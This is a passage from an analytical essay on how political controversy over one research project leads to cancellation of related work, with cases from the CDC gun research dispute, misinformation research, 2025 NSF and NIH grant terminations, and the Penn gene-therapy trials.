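Each of these disputes began with a judgement that went against somebody. A paper on the chemistry of nerve cells seldom has an organised opponent. A guideline against unnecessary back surgery threatens the income of some surgeons and companies, which gives them good reason to fight it. Far more patients would avoid an operation, but they don't know who they are and have no association to lobby for them. Government AI testers are exposed in the same way because they judge the products of a few rich companies.

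MACOS fits this pattern less well. Local districts, not the NSF, decided whether to use the course. But the NSF had paid to develop it and was paying to train teachers in it, which looked like a federal endorsement to angry parents. Publishers of rival textbooks also had a financial grievance. The NSF was safest when it paid for research and left others to decide what to do with the results, which is close to the position AHCPR adopted in 1996.

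In all three cases the contested work also cost little and was easy to separate from the rest. The NSF could stop training teachers without closing a laboratory, and the CDC could drop gun studies and continue its work on seat belts. This made the agencies more willing to give up the contested work, and doing so may have saved their larger programmes. By 1997 AHCPR no longer published anything that a spine surgeon would want to suppress, and the CDC had given the gun lobby little reason to attack the injury centre again.

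The timing weakens this explanation. The injury centre survived the attempt to close it in 1996, before its long retreat from gun research. Congress also decided to keep AHCPR before the agency ended its guideline programme. The NSF had powerful supporters in both parties, who might well have defeated the Bauman amendment even if the agency had fought harder for its courses. Giving up the contested work probably helped agencies avoid a second attack more than it helped them survive the first.

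The agencies' withdrawal also left the work to others or left it undone. Medical societies went on writing guidelines after AHCPR stopped, including societies whose members earned their living from the treatments under review. No substitute for the CDC in gun research had anything like its resources. Kellermann's critics had asked whether guns cause danger or people get guns because they are already in danger, and research on that question received little federal money for more than twenty years.

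## How far did the dispute over misinformation research reach?

The gun lobby accused the CDC of using research to promote a policy. Critics of misinformation research made the more serious charge that academics had helped the government censor Americans.

The complaint began with the Election Integrity Partnership, which tracked false claims about voting during the 2020 US election. The Stanford Internet Observatory and the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public ran it with two outside groups. Students and staff wrote up suspicious claims as "tickets" and sent some to social media companies. One ticket covered a rumour that ballots were invalid because voters had to fill them in with Sharpie pens. Government bodies could also submit tickets, although analysts sometimes judged these out of scope, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Chilling effect’ as misinformation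 research comes under attack* (2023). In 2021 the same four organisations started the Virality Project, which studied rumours about COVID-19 vaccines.

By its own count, the partnership reported 4,832 web addresses. The companies acted on 35% of them, usually by adding a label. Stanford University's *Stanford files amicus brief in Murthy v. Missouri* puts the count at 4,784 and denies that either project received federal money. It also disputes a claim that the partnership censored 22 million tweets. That figure counts all tweets that mentioned any of the ten most viral rumours.

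### The critics' case

The First Amendment bars the government from suppressing lawful speech. Critics argued that officials had evaded it by working through universities, which passed complaints to companies that had good reason to avoid displeasing the government. In a November 2023 report, the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee accused the partnership of helping the government to "launder its censorship activities". Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, objected to the field's vague terms. "Malinformation", for example, can mean true information that somebody considers misleading.

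The courts gave the critics some support. *Misinformation research is buckling under GOP legal attacks* (Nix, Zakrzewski and Menn, 2023) reports that in September 2023 a federal appeals court found that the White House, the FBI and senior health officials had probably violated the First Amendment by influencing companies' decisions about posts. But the same court struck down an order that had barred officials from working with Stanford's researchers. In June 2024 the Supreme Court rejected the case, by then called *Murthy v. Missouri*, because the plaintiffs had not shown standing to sue, so it did not decide whether officials had broken the law.

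The critics disagreed about how much of the research should stop. Turley told Times Higher Education that nobody would object to an academic who studied misinformation, only to projects that fought it in alliance with government and companies. The House report called the entire field a "pseudoscience" and a political ruse. If officials wanted the whole field gone, its losses were arguably intended rather than collateral damage. This argument is strong for studies of online falsehoods that lost money after November 2023, but weaker for work that stopped earlier or that shared only a word or an agency with those studies.

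### What happened at Stanford

Conservative groups sued the Stanford Internet Observatory and its researchers three times, and Judiciary Committee chairman Jim Jordan subpoenaed its documents. Stanford spent millions of dollars on its defence, according to Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled*. Alex Stamos, the founding director, told Jordan's staff in 2023 that legal fees were approaching $1 million. He said the investigation had been "pretty successful" in discouraging a study of the 2024 election.

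Stamos left the post that November. In June 2024 the research director, Renée DiResta, left after Stanford did not renew her contract. Platformer reported that another contract on the eight-person team had expired, that Stanford had told other staff to look for jobs elsewhere, and that the observatory would do no more research on elections.

Stanford disputed this account. The Stanford Internet Observatory said in an update that the university had not "shut down or dismantled" it because of outside pressure, and that Stamos had stepped back for personal reasons. However, its founding grants would soon run out. The observatory also said its staff would continue to study the psychology of misinformation around the 2024 election.

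The two explanations are compatible. When a founding grant ends, a university has to decide whether to raise more money, and a large legal bill makes that less attractive. Jackson (2024) interviewed researchers and funders for *What the Fate of the Stanford Internet Observatory Means for Disinformation Research* and found that foundations were still willing to fund such work, but universities were declining to seek the money. The dispute therefore probably ended Stanford's rapid tracking of election rumours. That tracking was the contested project itself, so its loss does not count as damage to other research.

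The observatory's child-safety work is a better candidate for collateral cancellation. Researchers there had recently found child sexual abuse material on social media and in the data that companies use to train AI models. Critics of the election project did not object to this work, which shared an office and staff with that project. But the work continued under Jeff Hancock, the observatory's faculty director, so it fails the test's third condition, that the work stopped. The observatory's journal, which had its own grant from the Omidyar Network, also continued.

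The dispute affected other research centres unevenly. The University of Washington's centre still analysed rumours in real time but stopped reporting them to companies. At the University of Wisconsin-Madison, Mike Wagner received a subpoena although his project, Course Correct, was not part of the partnership. Jordan's letter cited the project's NSF funding. Wagner's team renamed it Chime, partly to make it harder to misrepresent. Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub was hiring, with $3.8 million each from the Knight Foundation and Clemson. Its co-director, Darren Linvill, had testified to the House investigation and described the hub's work as more apolitical. The hub's growth suggests that misinformation research could still expand if it had a private funder and avoided election disputes.

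### The NIH programme that never opened

In 2021 Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, proposed a large programme on how people receive and use health information. It would cover conversations between doctors and patients as well as mass communication, on topics including nutrition, tobacco, mental health and cancer screening. Dean Schillinger of the University of California, San Francisco, hoped to use the programme to work with a Tagalog-language newspaper on accurate health information for Filipinos.

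The NIH was prepared to spend more than $150 million on the program over five years, according to KFF Health News' *The NIH Ices a Research Project. Is It Self-Censorship?* *Health Communication Science in the Balance* (Schillinger and Baron, 2023) puts the figure at $154 million. An advisory council approved the program's concept by 19 votes to 1 in 2022, and the NIH mentioned it in its budget document in March 2023. The acting director, Larry Tabak, halted the program that April. Some researchers didn't learn of the halt until June.

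The NIH gave several reasons. Its first notice cited the "regulatory and legal landscape around communication platforms". A spokesperson later blamed budget projections, but another told KFF Health News that the agency had no budget projection. The NIH eventually confirmed to Nix and colleagues that the lawsuit that became *Murthy v. Missouri* was one factor.

This programme is the best example of collateral cancellation from before 2025. Most of it was unrelated to the censorship complaint, and no critic had singled it out before Tabak acted. But its supporters had promoted it as an answer to misinformation, so it shared a label with the contested work. It would probably have gone ahead otherwise, since staff were preparing to invite applications later that year.

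The work the NIH stopped was still being planned, so nobody lost an existing grant. The NIH also says that approved concepts often go no further. The wider field kept its money, and an NIH working group estimated that the agency had spent $760 million on health communication research over five years. No court or committee had ordered the NIH to stop. The decision came weeks before a judge in Louisiana restricted officials' contact with social media companies, so it was a chilling effect rather than obedience to a ruling.

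### A $100,000 grant and a $61 million office

President Obama set up the State Department's Global Engagement Center in 2016 to counter terrorist messages, and Congress soon extended its work to propaganda from foreign states. By 2024 it had about 120 staff and an annual budget of $61 million, according to CyberScoop's *State Department’s disinformation office to close after funding nixed in NDAA*.

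Much of the anger at the centre concerned its grants. *State Department's Global Engagement Center accused of pushing censorship* (2024) reports that in 2021 the centre gave $100,000 to the Global Disinformation Index, a London group that rates news sites for advertisers. The grant was less than 0.2% of one year's budget for the centre. Critics said the index steered advertisers away from conservative outlets. Two such outlets, The Federalist and The Daily Wire, joined Texas in suing the centre over its support for the index and for NewsGuard, a similar company, according to The Daily Signal's *Obama's 'Censorship' Office Goes Bankrupt*. The New York Sun's *State Department Parts Ways With Liberal 'Disinformation' Watchdog* reported that the index received more than $300,000 in all through two State Department offices before the department stopped funding it.

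Some members of Congress tried to keep the centre open while restricting its grants. They proposed to extend it to 2031 and require the secretary of state to certify that no money would go to groups engaged in partisan activity or unconstitutional censorship. Congress left this proposal out of the defence bill, and a one-year extension also failed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Termination of the State Department’s Global Engagement Center* (2024). Many federal programmes continue after their authorisation lapses, but the law governing the centre ended it on 23 December 2024, so its opponents did not have to win a vote to abolish it.

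The case is weak that the dispute also ended the centre's reports on Russian propaganda, which had little to do with American news ratings but came from the same office as the disputed grants. The department planned to move the centre's staff and activities to other offices, so the work did not stop in December. The new secretary of state, Marco Rubio, closed the successor office in April 2025, and by then the administration opposed government work against disinformation in general. The department's inspector general had also found in 2022 that the centre relied too heavily on contractors and did not lead other agencies as the law required, though it was "generally effective" in supporting them.

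The index survived. The Ford Foundation's *Disinformation Index Inc* (2025) records a $300,000 grant for its US work, three times what the centre had given it. But the index lost money from the National Endowment for Democracy, which Congress funds, even though that grant was for activities outside the United States.

### Election security

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect American elections from hackers. It had also dealt with election rumours, and the critics considered it one of the main offenders on that subject. In March 2025 the agency told Congress that it had reviewed its election work with "a particular focus" on misinformation. It had paused all its election-security activities until a wider review was complete, according to CISA (2025). It had ended funding for several activities of the Election Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis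 Center (EI-ISAC).

The non-profit Center for Internet Security ran the EI-ISAC, which gave election officials threat analysis, live alerts and help responding to attacks. Newsday reported that CISA cut about $10 million a year from the non-profit's funding, which had covered both election work and part of a sister centre that serves state and local governments in general. The non-profit, which had received $27 million in fiscal year 2024 according to Votebeat (2025), could continue some services.

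The EI-ISAC was partly connected to the original complaint. In 2020 election officials sent it reports of false posts, which it passed to the platforms and the partnership. But its warnings about attacks on voter databases had no bearing on anyone's speech. These warnings shared an office and a budget with the rumour reports, and their federal funding stopped. They meet the first three conditions.

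The fourth condition, that the work would otherwise have continued, is less certain. Within days CISA was also making heavy cuts to the sister centre, which suggests that the administration may have wanted to save money on local cybersecurity anyway. The alerts probably still meet the condition, because CISA itself linked its election review to misinformation. CISA promised that officials could still get security assessments and help with recovery, but Shenna Bellows, Maine's secretary of state, told Governing that the government had "pulled the rug out" from under officials who relied on the free service.

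### How the NSF chose grants to cancel

On 18 April 2025 the NSF began to cancel grants that did not match its new priorities. NSF's *Updates on priorities* (2025) rules out support for research "with the goal of combating" misinformation that could be used to infringe Americans' speech rights. The first round removed about 430 grants worth $328 million (Nextgov/FCW, *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education*, 2025). By mid-May the total had passed 1,400 grants worth more than $1 billion (Myers, *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation*, 2025). Most of these grants concerned diversity, equity and inclusion, a separate controversy, but scores concerned online content.

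The NSF did not explain how it had chosen which grants to end until July 2026, in a lawsuit by University of California researchers. It had searched for keywords and had not assessed each grant individually, Higher Ed Dive reported. Most of the terms came from a 2024 report by Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, whose staff had searched project descriptions for 699 terms, according to ProPublica. They included "historically", "institutional" and "women". The NSF added terms about misinformation but did not list them for the court or say which term had led it to end each grant.

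These admissions concern grants to the University of California. Crease writes in *I'm yet another victim of the Trump administration's incompetence* that about 400 researchers across the country received the same letter on the first day, so the agency probably used the same method elsewhere.

A keyword search for "misinformation" finds projects that only mention it as well as those that fight it. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder had three NSF grants and lost the one she considered "totally safe", a grant for teaching people about AI. Miller and Zimmer (2025) report in *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards* that Fiesler suspected the word "misinformation" in its abstract was the reason. Eric Wustrow, a computer engineer at the same university, lost a grant to study ways around internet censorship in China. Wustrow thought officials might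 have seen the word "censorship" and assumed the worst.

The Rochester Institute of Technology lost a grant to build a tool that detects AI-generated photos and videos. Nextgov/FCW also lists cancelled grants on advancing AI, election security and the protection of cyber-physical systems (machines under computer control). Neither Nextgov/FCW nor Myers names a cancelled grant for privacy research or "trustworthy AI", so the evidence of damage to AI research mostly concerns deepfakes and public education.

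Wustrow's grant is the clearest case of collateral cancellation here, because it helped people escape censorship, which the critics said they wanted. Fiesler's also counts, if her guess about the abstract is right. Both awards were active, and Fiesler's had more than a year left. The deepfake detector is harder to classify. No one is known to have complained about it, but a platform could use it to decide which posts to label, so a critic who opposed all technology for policing content would have considered it a target.

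Most studies of misinformation itself fail the test by 2025, because Congress and then the administration had attacked the field by name. A Boston University project on how to encourage social media users to verify their sources fails for this reason, even though Myers found no grant abstract that called for censorship. The NIH cancelled at least a dozen projects on misinformation or conspiracy theories, including some on false beliefs about cancer and HIV treatment. Those projects were far from the election dispute, but they were within the field that officials meant to stop.

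### What the courts restored

In June 2025 Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco ordered three agencies to reinstate University of California researchers' grants that the agencies had ended by form letter. The NSF restored 114 awards within a week. It did not extend the awards' end dates to make up for lost time, though researchers could ask for an extension.

In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld part of the order and reversed part (*Thakur v. Trump*, 2026). The protected grants were worth about $324 million across the three agencies (Feldesman, *Ninth Circuit Orders Reinstatement of Federal Research Grants*, 2026). On 16 November the Supreme Court turned down the administration's appeal. Reports of the sum at stake range from $150 million (Lee, *UC research grants*, 2026) to roughly $1 billion (CalMatters, *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's effort to impose DEI policies*,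 2026).

The researchers want a final ruling that the cancellations were unconstitutional. Five agencies, including the NSF and the NIH, have admitted that they chose to cancel grants that "expressed, or were presumed to express" views the administration disliked. The government argues that the First Amendment does not apply to grants awarded by competition, according to Law360's *DOJ Seeks To Beat UC Researchers' Challenge Of Grant Axings*. Judge Lin had scheduled a hearing on the researchers' request for 20 October 2026.

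Scientists outside California have had less success. A judge in Washington declined to freeze about 1,600 NSF grant cancellations while a separate lawsuit continued, according to E&E News' *Trump’s NSF wins early legal dispute over canceled grants*. The Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that researchers who wanted NIH money back must go to the Court of Federal Claims, which hears financial claims against the government. A Massachusetts ruling on 17 July 2026 may help more of them. Gillies (2026) reported in *Federal Judge Rules Trump Administration Can Not Terminate Billions in Federal Grants* that the judge held that the administration cannot end existing grants merely because its priorities have changed.

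Many of the canceled grants to University of California researchers therefore resumed. Lin's order does not cover Fiesler and Wustrow, who work in Colorado.

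## How does controversy spread from one project to the rest?

As far as anyone knows, no critic had complained about Eric Wustrow's research on getting around Chinese internet censorship before the NSF cancelled the grant. The dispute behind the cancellation had begun years earlier with other researchers, who reported false election claims to social media companies. Controversy usually takes several steps to get from a contested project to work like Wustrow's:

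1. A shared label, office or budget line groups projects together, as the name Total Information Awareness did with DARPA's surveillance and translation software.
2. Critics and journalists describe the group by its most objectionable member, as two senators did with DARPA's futures market.
3. Decision-makers cut at the level they can see, as Congress did when anger at one school course cost the NSF's other courses their money for teacher training.
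4. Broad legal wording or a keyword search catches more work, as the 2025 order on gain-of-function research caught tuberculosis grants.
5. Administrators do more than the rules require, as the CDC did when it nearly stopped funding research on guns.
6. Researchers reword their proposals, change subject or leave, as many gun researchers did afterwards.
7. Partners and donors withdraw, as the National Endowment for Democracy did from the Global Disinformation Index.

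Few disputes include every step, and the order can vary. Recombinant DNA research frightened many people in the 1970s, but Congress never cut its funding. In 2023 the NIH dropped its health communication programme although no legislator had singled it out.

### Why outsiders blame the neighbours

The best measurements of harm to neighbouring research come from retractions, the formal withdrawal of published papers. In *Retractions*, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014) studied 1,104 retracted biomedical papers. They used the software behind PubMed, a database of medical research, to find papers on similar subjects that came out before each retraction and shared no author with the retracted paper. They compared each of these papers with the articles printed just before and after it in the same journal issue.

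The retracted papers lost about 69% of their yearly citations. Papers on similar subjects lost 5.7%, and the gap was still widening ten years later. Papers on similar subjects lost nothing when the reason for the retraction had no bearing on the results, as when a publisher printed an article twice by mistake.

The effect on whole fields looks much larger. After a retraction that left a paper's results worthless, scientists published about 27% fewer papers in that field than in comparison fields. The field's NIH grants fell by about 68% and its NIH money by about 74%. These funding figures probably overstate the cuts, because Azoulay and colleagues counted a grant only if it led to a paper in the field within three years. If a laboratory kept its grant but changed subject, the field would appear to have lost that funding.

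Scientists may have had a good reason to leave, since a retraction can show that a line of research has less promise than people thought. But they may also have feared for their reputations. Azoulay and colleagues found two signs of this fear. Related papers lost 7.8% of their citations after a fraud but none, on average, after an honest mistake, even though the retracted results were equally useless in both cases. Scientists at companies, who have less reason to worry about academic status, went on citing the related papers almost as much as before.

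This evidence for stigma is suggestive but not conclusive, since one fraud may be a good reason to suspect others in related research. The stem cell scandal of 2005 shows the harm stigma can do. After the journal *Science* retracted Woo-Suk Hwang's claim to have cloned human embryos for stem cells, South Korea cut back its investment in stem cell research for five years. Harvard researchers later showed that some of the team's lesser findings were useful.

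The fields in this study are sets of papers with similar keywords, and the papers in a field may have had many different funders. The results therefore can't show what happens to unrelated projects that share an office or a budget line. Retractions also differ from many political scandals in that they concern the quality of evidence rather than values.

A company's mistakes also hurt others in its industry. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) say this happens partly because outsiders can't easily see inside a firm. Regulators, customers and investors can't easily tell a safe chemical plant from a dangerous one, so an accident at one plant lowers their opinion of the others. A research office has the same problem, because few outsiders could name its projects.

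Barnett and King tested the idea on the US chemical industry. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. They looked at 92 smaller accidents between 1980 and 2000, all of which had injured or killed someone. Using a sample of 735 firms, they tracked the share prices of other firms with chemical operations for five days after each accident. Allowing for movements in the whole market, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3% of their share price before Bhopal and about 1.1% afterwards.

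At the end of the 1980s the chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that required members to explain their risks to people living near their plants. Afterwards, an accident at one firm did negligible harm to the others. Barnett and King checked whether memories of Bhopal had simply faded, and found no clear sign of it. The improvement came because accidents at member firms did less damage to other firms. Members got no extra protection when another firm had an accident.

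Earlier research had found that Responsible Care members cut their pollution no faster than other firms. The program therefore probably worked more by reassuring outsiders than by improving the plants, although Barnett and King did not measure how much the firms communicated.

The study is good evidence that outsiders blame neighbours, but weak evidence of how much funding a research portfolio would lose. Only about 4% of its observations come from before Bhopal, so the figure of 0.3% is based on a handful of accidents. Share prices are also a poor stand-in for research budgets, because investors can mark a firm down by 1% and reverse that the next week, while a laboratory that loses a year's grant may never reopen.

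### Years of calm, then a sudden cut

A portfolio can attract no attention for years and then lose its funding within months. Political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explain such changes with the idea of a policy image, the mix of facts and feelings through which the public and politicians understand a policy. While the image is favourable, a small circle of specialists usually runs the policy and few others take an interest. When the image turns bad, newcomers get involved and ask different questions, and politicians who had ignored the policy see a reason to step in.

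The chemical industry fits this account well. After controlling for the number of injuries and for deaths, Barnett and King found that an accident did more than three times as much harm to other firms after Bhopal as before it. People interpreted the accidents differently, though they were no worse. In 1985, a Monsanto executive complained that "every chemical incident becomes a national story now."

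DARPA's futures market also drew little public objection until the outcry over Total Information Awareness changed how people saw the office that ran both. The same proposal might have survived in a different office or an earlier year.

The idea of policy images is more useful for explaining a collapse afterwards than for predicting one, because nobody knows in advance which event will change opinion. But if the idea is right, a long period without controversy is weak evidence that a portfolio is safe, because few outsiders may have looked at it.

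### Cutting what officials can see

Once politicians decide to act, they often act on a whole category because they can't tell its members apart. In research, that category is often a programme. Barnett and King note that in the chemical industry, the US government charged all producers a fee to clean up toxic waste dumps when it could not establish which companies had contributed to them.

The NIH's FIRST programme helped 18 institutions recruit diverse groups of early-career scientists. *Impacts on faculty following political shifts and grant terminations* (Lockridge, Martell and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agency ended every FIRST award in spring 2025 "regardless of the research focus" of the scientists it supported. FIRST was a target because the administration objected to diversity programmes in general, but the scientists hired through it were studying subjects such as Alzheimer's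 disease, attention disorders in children and the detection of disease in waste water.

Lockridge and colleagues evaluated FIRST and support its aims. They drew on 28 interviews from three sites. The interviews were meant to record scientists' early experiences, not the effects of a closure, and can't show how many research projects stopped.

Counts of the 2025 terminations are more precise but do not explain why the grants were cut. CIDRAP's *Women, early-career investigators hit hardest by 2025 NIH grant cuts* (2026) describes a study that found that, between February and August 2025, NIH terminated 2,291 awards and froze another 1,534 partway through. The terminations eliminated about $2.5 billion. A separate study, of clinical trials that lost NIH grants, had no data on the reasons for termination, according to AJMC (2025). Without the reasons, nobody can tell which grants officials objected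 to and which were cut along with them.

### What a word search catches

In December 2025 the NIH introduced software that checks grant applications against a list of at least 235 terms. Plaintiffs in a class action lawsuit allege the agency built the tool from words that appeared often in the grants it had terminated that year. If so, an ordinary word could get onto the list because it happened to appear in cancelled grants, and the software could then flag applications on other subjects that use the same word.

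In *Still funded, no longer counted*, Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026) found at least one of the 235 terms in 6.4% of new NIH awards in fiscal year 2015 and in 15.8% in 2024. Use of the terms also rose within the work of the same scientists and at the NSF, which suggests that many researchers had adopted fashionable vocabulary without changing what they studied. A search for these terms in 2025 would therefore have found many projects that it would have missed ten years earlier.

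The damage depends on whether anyone reads the results of a keyword search. The NSF admitted in court that it had not assessed each University of California grant individually. At the NIH, people seem to have read more closely when they removed sensitive language from continuing grants in 2025. Xie and colleagues found that terms disappeared from 40.6% of the summaries that used them in the sense officials disliked, but from only 2.4% of those where the only match was an innocent phrase such as "a minority of cells".

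Even careful editing removed more than it appeared to target. The 2025 orders and guidance had not mentioned students as a group. But when every reference to students shared a sentence with a politically sensitive term, only 76% of the revised summaries still mentioned them, compared with 95% when at least one reference was in a sentence without such a term.

Sensitive vocabulary explains only some of the cuts. Officials terminated 46.7% of the awards that named sexual and gender minorities, against 4.8% of awards overall, although most of those terminations may since have been reversed. After Xie and colleagues controlled for sensitive vocabulary, NIH institute and grant type, these awards were still 37.8 percentage points more likely to be terminated. The gap was 3.2 points for awards that named Hispanic people and close to zero for those that named Black people. Officials apparently objected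 to research on sexual and gender minorities as such, so most of those losses were probably intended rather than collateral.

### Caution inside the agency

Administrators have reason to stop more projects than a rule requires. They may lose their jobs if they approve a project that later offends a politician, whereas stopping a harmless one may only bring an angry letter from a scientist.

Unclear rules make controversy spread further. An NIH programme director told Government Executive (2026) that staff at one institute have to certify that grant documents do not contain words flagged by the agency's software. The staff had never received the list, so they pooled their experience to compile their own list of terms that had caused trouble. Anyone working from such a list has good reason to avoid similar words too, including some that the software would not flag.

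In its official guidance, which is narrower, the NIH tells staff to examine each flagged award by hand and suggests replacing "health equity" and "structural racism" with measurable concepts, according to NOTUS's *NIH Pauses New Funding for Grants That Include ‘Health Equity,’ ‘Structural Racism’*. Asking for measurable variables is scientifically reasonable, and a grant that survives with clearer wording has not lost much.

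Delay may also have encouraged concessions. Xie and colleagues found that, among continuing grants that had contained sensitive terms, 27.8% of those the NIH renewed on time in 2025 no longer contained any of those terms, compared with 54.6% of those renewed more than 90 days late. Scientists waiting to pay their staff may have agreed to larger changes, or larger changes may have taken longer to negotiate.

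Over-compliance is hard to measure because researchers would need to know what the rules strictly required, which even officials often don't know. The evidence for it comes mainly from individual cases, such as the CDC's long withdrawal from gun research.

### How researchers respond

Scientists can change their behaviour even when nobody loses a grant. In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman from Pennsylvania, proposed an amendment to cancel five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour. The House rejected it by two votes. In October members of Congress questioned the NIH's director about ten grants, and the next day a congressional aide mistakenly sent the agency a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 scientists. Most of the grants concerned sexual behaviour, drug use or other subjects connected with HIV. A conservative Christian lobby group later said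 it had written the list. The NIH reviewed the grants, defended all of them and withdrew no money.

For *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) interviewed 30 of the scientists whose grants Congress or the list had named, then surveyed all 162. Of the 82 who replied, 51% said they now removed "red flag" words such as "gay" and "needle-exchange" from their applications. One scientist explained, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'." NIH staff often recommended removing such words.

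About a quarter of the scientists went further. Seven per cent reframed their studies to make them less sensitive, for example by studying married couples instead of single people. Another 17% dropped a study or decided not to renew it. Four of the 82 changed careers, and one of these left academic research. But about a tenth said the attack had made them proud to be on the list, and most of the scientists kept applying to the NIH because private funders could not pay for large studies.

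The scientists answered two to three years after the events and may have misremembered their reasons. Only half of those Kempner contacted replied, and three refused because they feared that someone might subpoena the data. The survey also covered only scientists whose own grants critics had named, which is a greater limitation when judging the effect on a whole portfolio. Colleagues doing related work may have been less frightened, or may have decided never to enter the field, and the survey would have missed them.

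The rewording in 2025 was much faster and came partly on official instructions. In March, NIH issued guidance telling staff to have "DEI language" (references to diversity, equity and inclusion) removed from grants that did not support DEI activities. Xie and colleagues compared the 2024 and 2025 summaries of continuing NIH awards. Of the 5,461 summaries that contained at least one of the 235 terms in 2024, 39.7% contained none in 2025. A year earlier, the figure was 0.08%.

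The rewording also distorted the NIH's statistics. The agency uses software to sort grants into categories and reports its spending on each to Congress. Among projects in the minority health category that were still receiving money, 99.4% of those with unchanged summaries stayed in the category, compared with 15.7% of those whose new summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic group. Reviewers examined a random sample of 50 projects that had dropped out this way and judged that 42 had met the category's definition in 2024.

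Published spending on minority health research fell from $2.6 billion to $1.9 billion in one year. Xie and colleagues analysed grants that made up about 70% of that spending. About a fifth of the fall in those grants came from projects that kept their funding but were no longer labelled as minority health research. Anyone trying to identify collateral cancellations could therefore mistake relabelled projects for cancelled ones.

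Some of the research may also have changed along with the words. Reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects that no longer named a group, and found that 49 had changed a stated aim or another part of the study concerning that group. Xie and colleagues could not observe the research itself. Registered clinical trials ended early slightly more often when a grant's summary had dropped a group's name (4.5% against 2.5%), but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

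Leaving research is a more lasting response than rewording. *Federal Policy Changes and Career Stability Among NIH K-Award Recipients* (Shalev, Nowels and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,904 scientists with early-career NIH grants. Of these, 18% felt much less likely to continue in research than a year before, and the same percentage reported disruptions to their funding. Because the survey measured intentions rather than departures and concerned federal policy as a whole, it can't show how many people one controversy would drive out.

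### When partners and donors pull back

Collaborators may withdraw from people who have done nothing wrong. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* found that after the NIH investigated American scientists over their links with China, scientists who had previously worked with Chinese colleagues published less in the life sciences. The study also included interviews with 12 scientists, most of whom had past, current or planned projects with colleagues in China. They were generally reluctant to start or continue such work, although the NIH had suspended funding for only two of them. Twelve volunteers are too few to show how common this reluctance was, but their accounts suggest that an investigation can also end partnerships that were not under investigation.

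Insurers reacted similarly after Bhopal. According to Barnett and King, a trade magazine reported in 1985 that insurers were ready to treat any business connected with chemicals as another Bhopal, even if it posed no danger to the public. A research project can face the same difficulty if a hospital partner or a university's lawyers decide that any link to a disputed field is too risky.

There is less evidence about private donors, and some of it suggests they react differently. In the misinformation dispute, foundations remained willing to fund the work, and one supported the Global Disinformation Index after government-funded bodies had dropped it. Some donors see an attack as a reason to give. But private money may not be able to replace public money, since few foundations could match the NIH's spending.

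### How much does the size of a group matter?

A small model with invented numbers can illustrate why it is risky to put many projects under one label or budget line.

Suppose a portfolio contains 20 projects. Each has a 1% chance of a scandal in any year, and each scandal has a 30% chance of stopping the whole portfolio. Each project then has a 0.3% chance per year of stopping the portfolio (0.01 × 0.30). The chance that at least one of the 20 does so in a given year is 1 − 0.997^20, or about 5.8%. Over five years, the chance is 1 − 0.997^100, or about 26%.

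Now suppose that the same projects belong to four separate groups of five.

| | One group of 20 | Four groups of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk that a given group stops | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| Five-year risk that a given group stops | 26% | 7.2% |
| Yearly risk that at least one group stops | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Average number of projects lost to group closures in a year | 1.2 | 0.3 |

Splitting the portfolio does not change the chance that some group will close, but a closure now usually ends 5 projects instead of 20.

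The most important assumption is that scandals occur independently and that closing one group doesn't affect the others. In practice, projects may share a careless manager, and journalists who expose one project may then investigate others in the portfolio. The closure of one group may also encourage critics to attack the next. If each closure had a 50% chance of causing all the other groups to close, the yearly risk to a given group would be about 3.7%. If it always did, the risk would be 5.8%, the same as without the split.

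The model also keeps the 30% figure constant, but a change in policy image could raise it suddenly. At 60%, the yearly risk to the group of 20 would be about 11%.

Small groups may have fewer defenders, so a scandal might be more likely to close them. If a scandal had a 60% chance of closing a group of five, the group's yearly risk of closure would be about 3.0%. Even if every scandal closed the group, the risk would be 4.9%, still below that of the large group. But a small group is an easier target for ordinary budget cuts, which the model leaves out. An extra risk of about 4.4% a year from those cuts would cancel the benefit of splitting.

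## When is it right to stop the other work too?

Dividing a portfolio protects sound projects from an unsound one, but a visible failure is sometimes the first sign of a fault that many projects share. If an ethics board approves studies without discussing them, a death in one study is a reason to worry about all the others, even if nobody has complained about them. The same is true if the projects share a safety system that doesn't work or a manager who ignores warnings.

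A halt can therefore meet all four conditions for collateral cancellation and still be right. US regulators relied on this reasoning after two deaths in medical experiments, one in 1999 and one in 2001.

### The gene therapy trials at Penn

In September 1999, Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a genetic disorder that kept his liver from processing ammonia properly, took part in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania's Institute for Human Gene Therapy. Doctors infused a modified cold virus, carrying a working copy of the gene he needed, into the artery that supplies the liver. The trial tested the safety of rising doses, and the researchers did not expect it to benefit the participants. Gelsinger was the 18th participant and the second to get the highest dose. He had a massive immune reaction and died four days after the infusion, as Steinbrook recounts in *The Gelsinger Case*.

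The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected the trial that winter and listed 18 problems. According to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Clinical Trials Put on Hold at Gene-Therapy Lab*, the researchers had treated Gelsinger even though his ammonia level had been over the trial's limit the day before. They had also continued the trial after two earlier patients had severe toxic reactions, without immediately reporting those reactions to the FDA.

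The trial stopped when Gelsinger died. On 21 January 2000 the FDA put a hold on it and on the institute's seven other trial applications. Five of the eight studies were active, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Experts debate FDA charges impact* (2000). The agency wrote to the institute that the faults in oversight were serious enough to suggest that similar ones "may exist" in the other studies (FDA, 2000). It was inferring this, since it had inspected only one trial. To have the hold lifted, the institute had to submit a monitoring plan and review every study for breaches of the rules.

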